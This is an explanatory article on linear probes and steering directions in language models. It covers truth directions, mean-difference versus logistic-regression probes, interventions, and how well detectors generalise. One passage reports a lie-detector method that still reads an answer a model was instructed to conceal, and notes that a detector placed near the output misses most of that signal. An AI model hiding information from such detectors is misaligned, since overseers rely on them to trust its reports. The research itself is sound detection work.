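To see whether a model uses a direction, researchers add it to the hidden state as the model runs and measure how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark first had to find where in the text to add it. They gave Llama 2 a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced the model's activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", so the model appeared to store information about the whole statement there.

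They then added each probe's direction at those positions to make false statements look true, and subtracted it to make true ones look false. None of the probes had been trained on the test statements, which gave English translations of Spanish words. In the table, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model treated the altered statements like unaltered statements of the opposite kind.

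| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
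| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mean difference had a much larger effect in the 13B model, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the 70B model every gap in the table was smaller, and logistic regression had the larger effect in all three true-to-false comparisons.

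The size of the push may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. Under this rule, the push for logistic regression is usually shorter than the push for the mean difference, and never longer. In the two-electrode example, the mean difference adds 2 to the first channel. The push along the classifier's direction adds 0.4 to the first channel and subtracts 0.8 from the second, which raises the score by the same amount but is less than half as long. A later layer that used only the first channel would respond five times as strongly to the mean difference, while one that calculated x_1 − 2x_2 would respond equally to both.

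Sadeghi and Becker made the comparison fairer by adjusting every push so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The directions that best detected truthfulness moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for changing the output lay closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection. They calculated all their directions by formula, so the result may not hold exactly for probes trained by logistic regression.

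The size of the mean difference's advantage is less certain. For sentiment, the best detectors initially moved the output about as much as the mean difference did. When the researchers used the same texts for detection and intervention, a direction near the best detector had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. For truthfulness in Gemma, the same change reversed the result. The probe-like direction became 1.3 times as effective as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost two thirds of its effect.

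Even a direction that works well may be only part of what a model uses. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) took pairs of requests that led a model to choose different tools and split the difference between their hidden states into the part along a steering direction and the remainder. Across 29 layers of five models, the part along the direction produced 30% to 84% of the full effect on the choice of tool, and the remainder produced 17% to 49%. Adding a random vector of the same length as the part along the direction had a far smaller effect.

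### Three findings that are easy to confuse

A claim that a probe has "found" truth in a model can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Finding | Test |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts the property | Measure its accuracy on new labelled texts |
| The probe relies on a dimension | Redraw that dimension's value in the probe's input and see whether the class changes |
| The language model uses a direction | Change the activations along it in the running model and measure the output |

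Gemma's mean difference shows that a direction can be poor at detecting true answers and still shift a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker measured detection by the chance that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The mean difference scored only 0.60 in Gemma, compared with 0.97 for the best probe. Yet adding it shifted Gemma's answers almost as much as the corresponding direction shifted Qwen's. They report that Gemma's mean difference has a large component that helps with neither detection nor shifting answers, which may come from the model's very large activations.

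Redrawing a dimension's values tests how much an already trained probe relies on that dimension, while training a new probe without it tests whether the other dimensions can replace it. They often can when many carry the same information. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the second approach, comparing probes trained on full hidden states, on hidden states without their main direction of variation, and on that direction alone.

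The same redundancy complicates tests on the language model. If removing a direction leaves the output unchanged, the model may have the information elsewhere, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction cannot show whether the information is necessary. It also warns that a coefficient fitted to standardised activations has to be divided by the dimension's standard deviation before it is used to change the original activations. Otherwise, the experiment will test a different direction from the one the probe used to make its predictions.

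A direction can change a model's output without representing the property it is named for. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the direction derived from likely and unlikely text strongly affected true-or-false answers, although probes trained on that text classified truth poorly overall. Among the Spanish translations, true statements were also much more probable as text than false ones, so the direction could have affected the answers without representing truth.

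Adding a random direction can also change a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker added a direction for "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models seldom repeated when asked again, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. These differences are large enough to show that the "unknown" direction matters, but its effect is smaller than the first set of increases suggests.

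### Probes as detectors

Someone who only wants to detect false statements doesn't need to interpret the coefficients. As with a brain–computer interface, a suppressor is useful if it makes the decisions more accurate. Researchers therefore sometimes use different directions for different purposes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the mean difference to trace causes inside a model and a covariance-corrected direction to measure accuracy.

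A probe can also detect information that a model's answers do not reveal. When instructions led Gemma 2 9B to conceal an answer, the method in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* reached a recognition score of 0.85 at layer 24 of 43. In the last layers, the score fell back towards the level for facts the model did not know, so a detector placed near the output would have missed most of the signal.

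A detector is useful only if it still works on texts unlike its training data, and the evidence that probes do so is mixed. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". These probes were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models, whichever training method was used. This is strong evidence that the probes had not merely learned something about numbers.

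However, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". A likely cause is that true statements tend to be probable when they are simple but not when they are negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some data sets of negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data made the truth probes more accurate, mostly on other negated statements.

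Even a test on new examples can be too easy. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps both answers to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data, because a probe could otherwise use their shared wording. Sadeghi and Becker also split their data by question, but all their truth data came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, so their best probes' scores of 0.96 to 0.97 are weak evidence that the probes would detect other kinds of falsehood. Marks and Tegmark's tests cover more topics, but most of their statements are short and uncontroversial, unlike much of what people ask language models.

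Probes carried over well between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the hidden states of two models on neutral text only, then used it to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their effect on the output, although some of the loss may come from the map.

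A detector should also beat simpler methods that need no access to activations. In the experiment with factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker compared their probe with the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. In Llama and Gemma, the probe was better at identifying questions that the model could not answer correctly in six attempts, and in Qwen the two methods were equally good. But the uncertainty measure was better at separating wrong answers that the model seldom repeated from those it gave consistently, with scores of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe.
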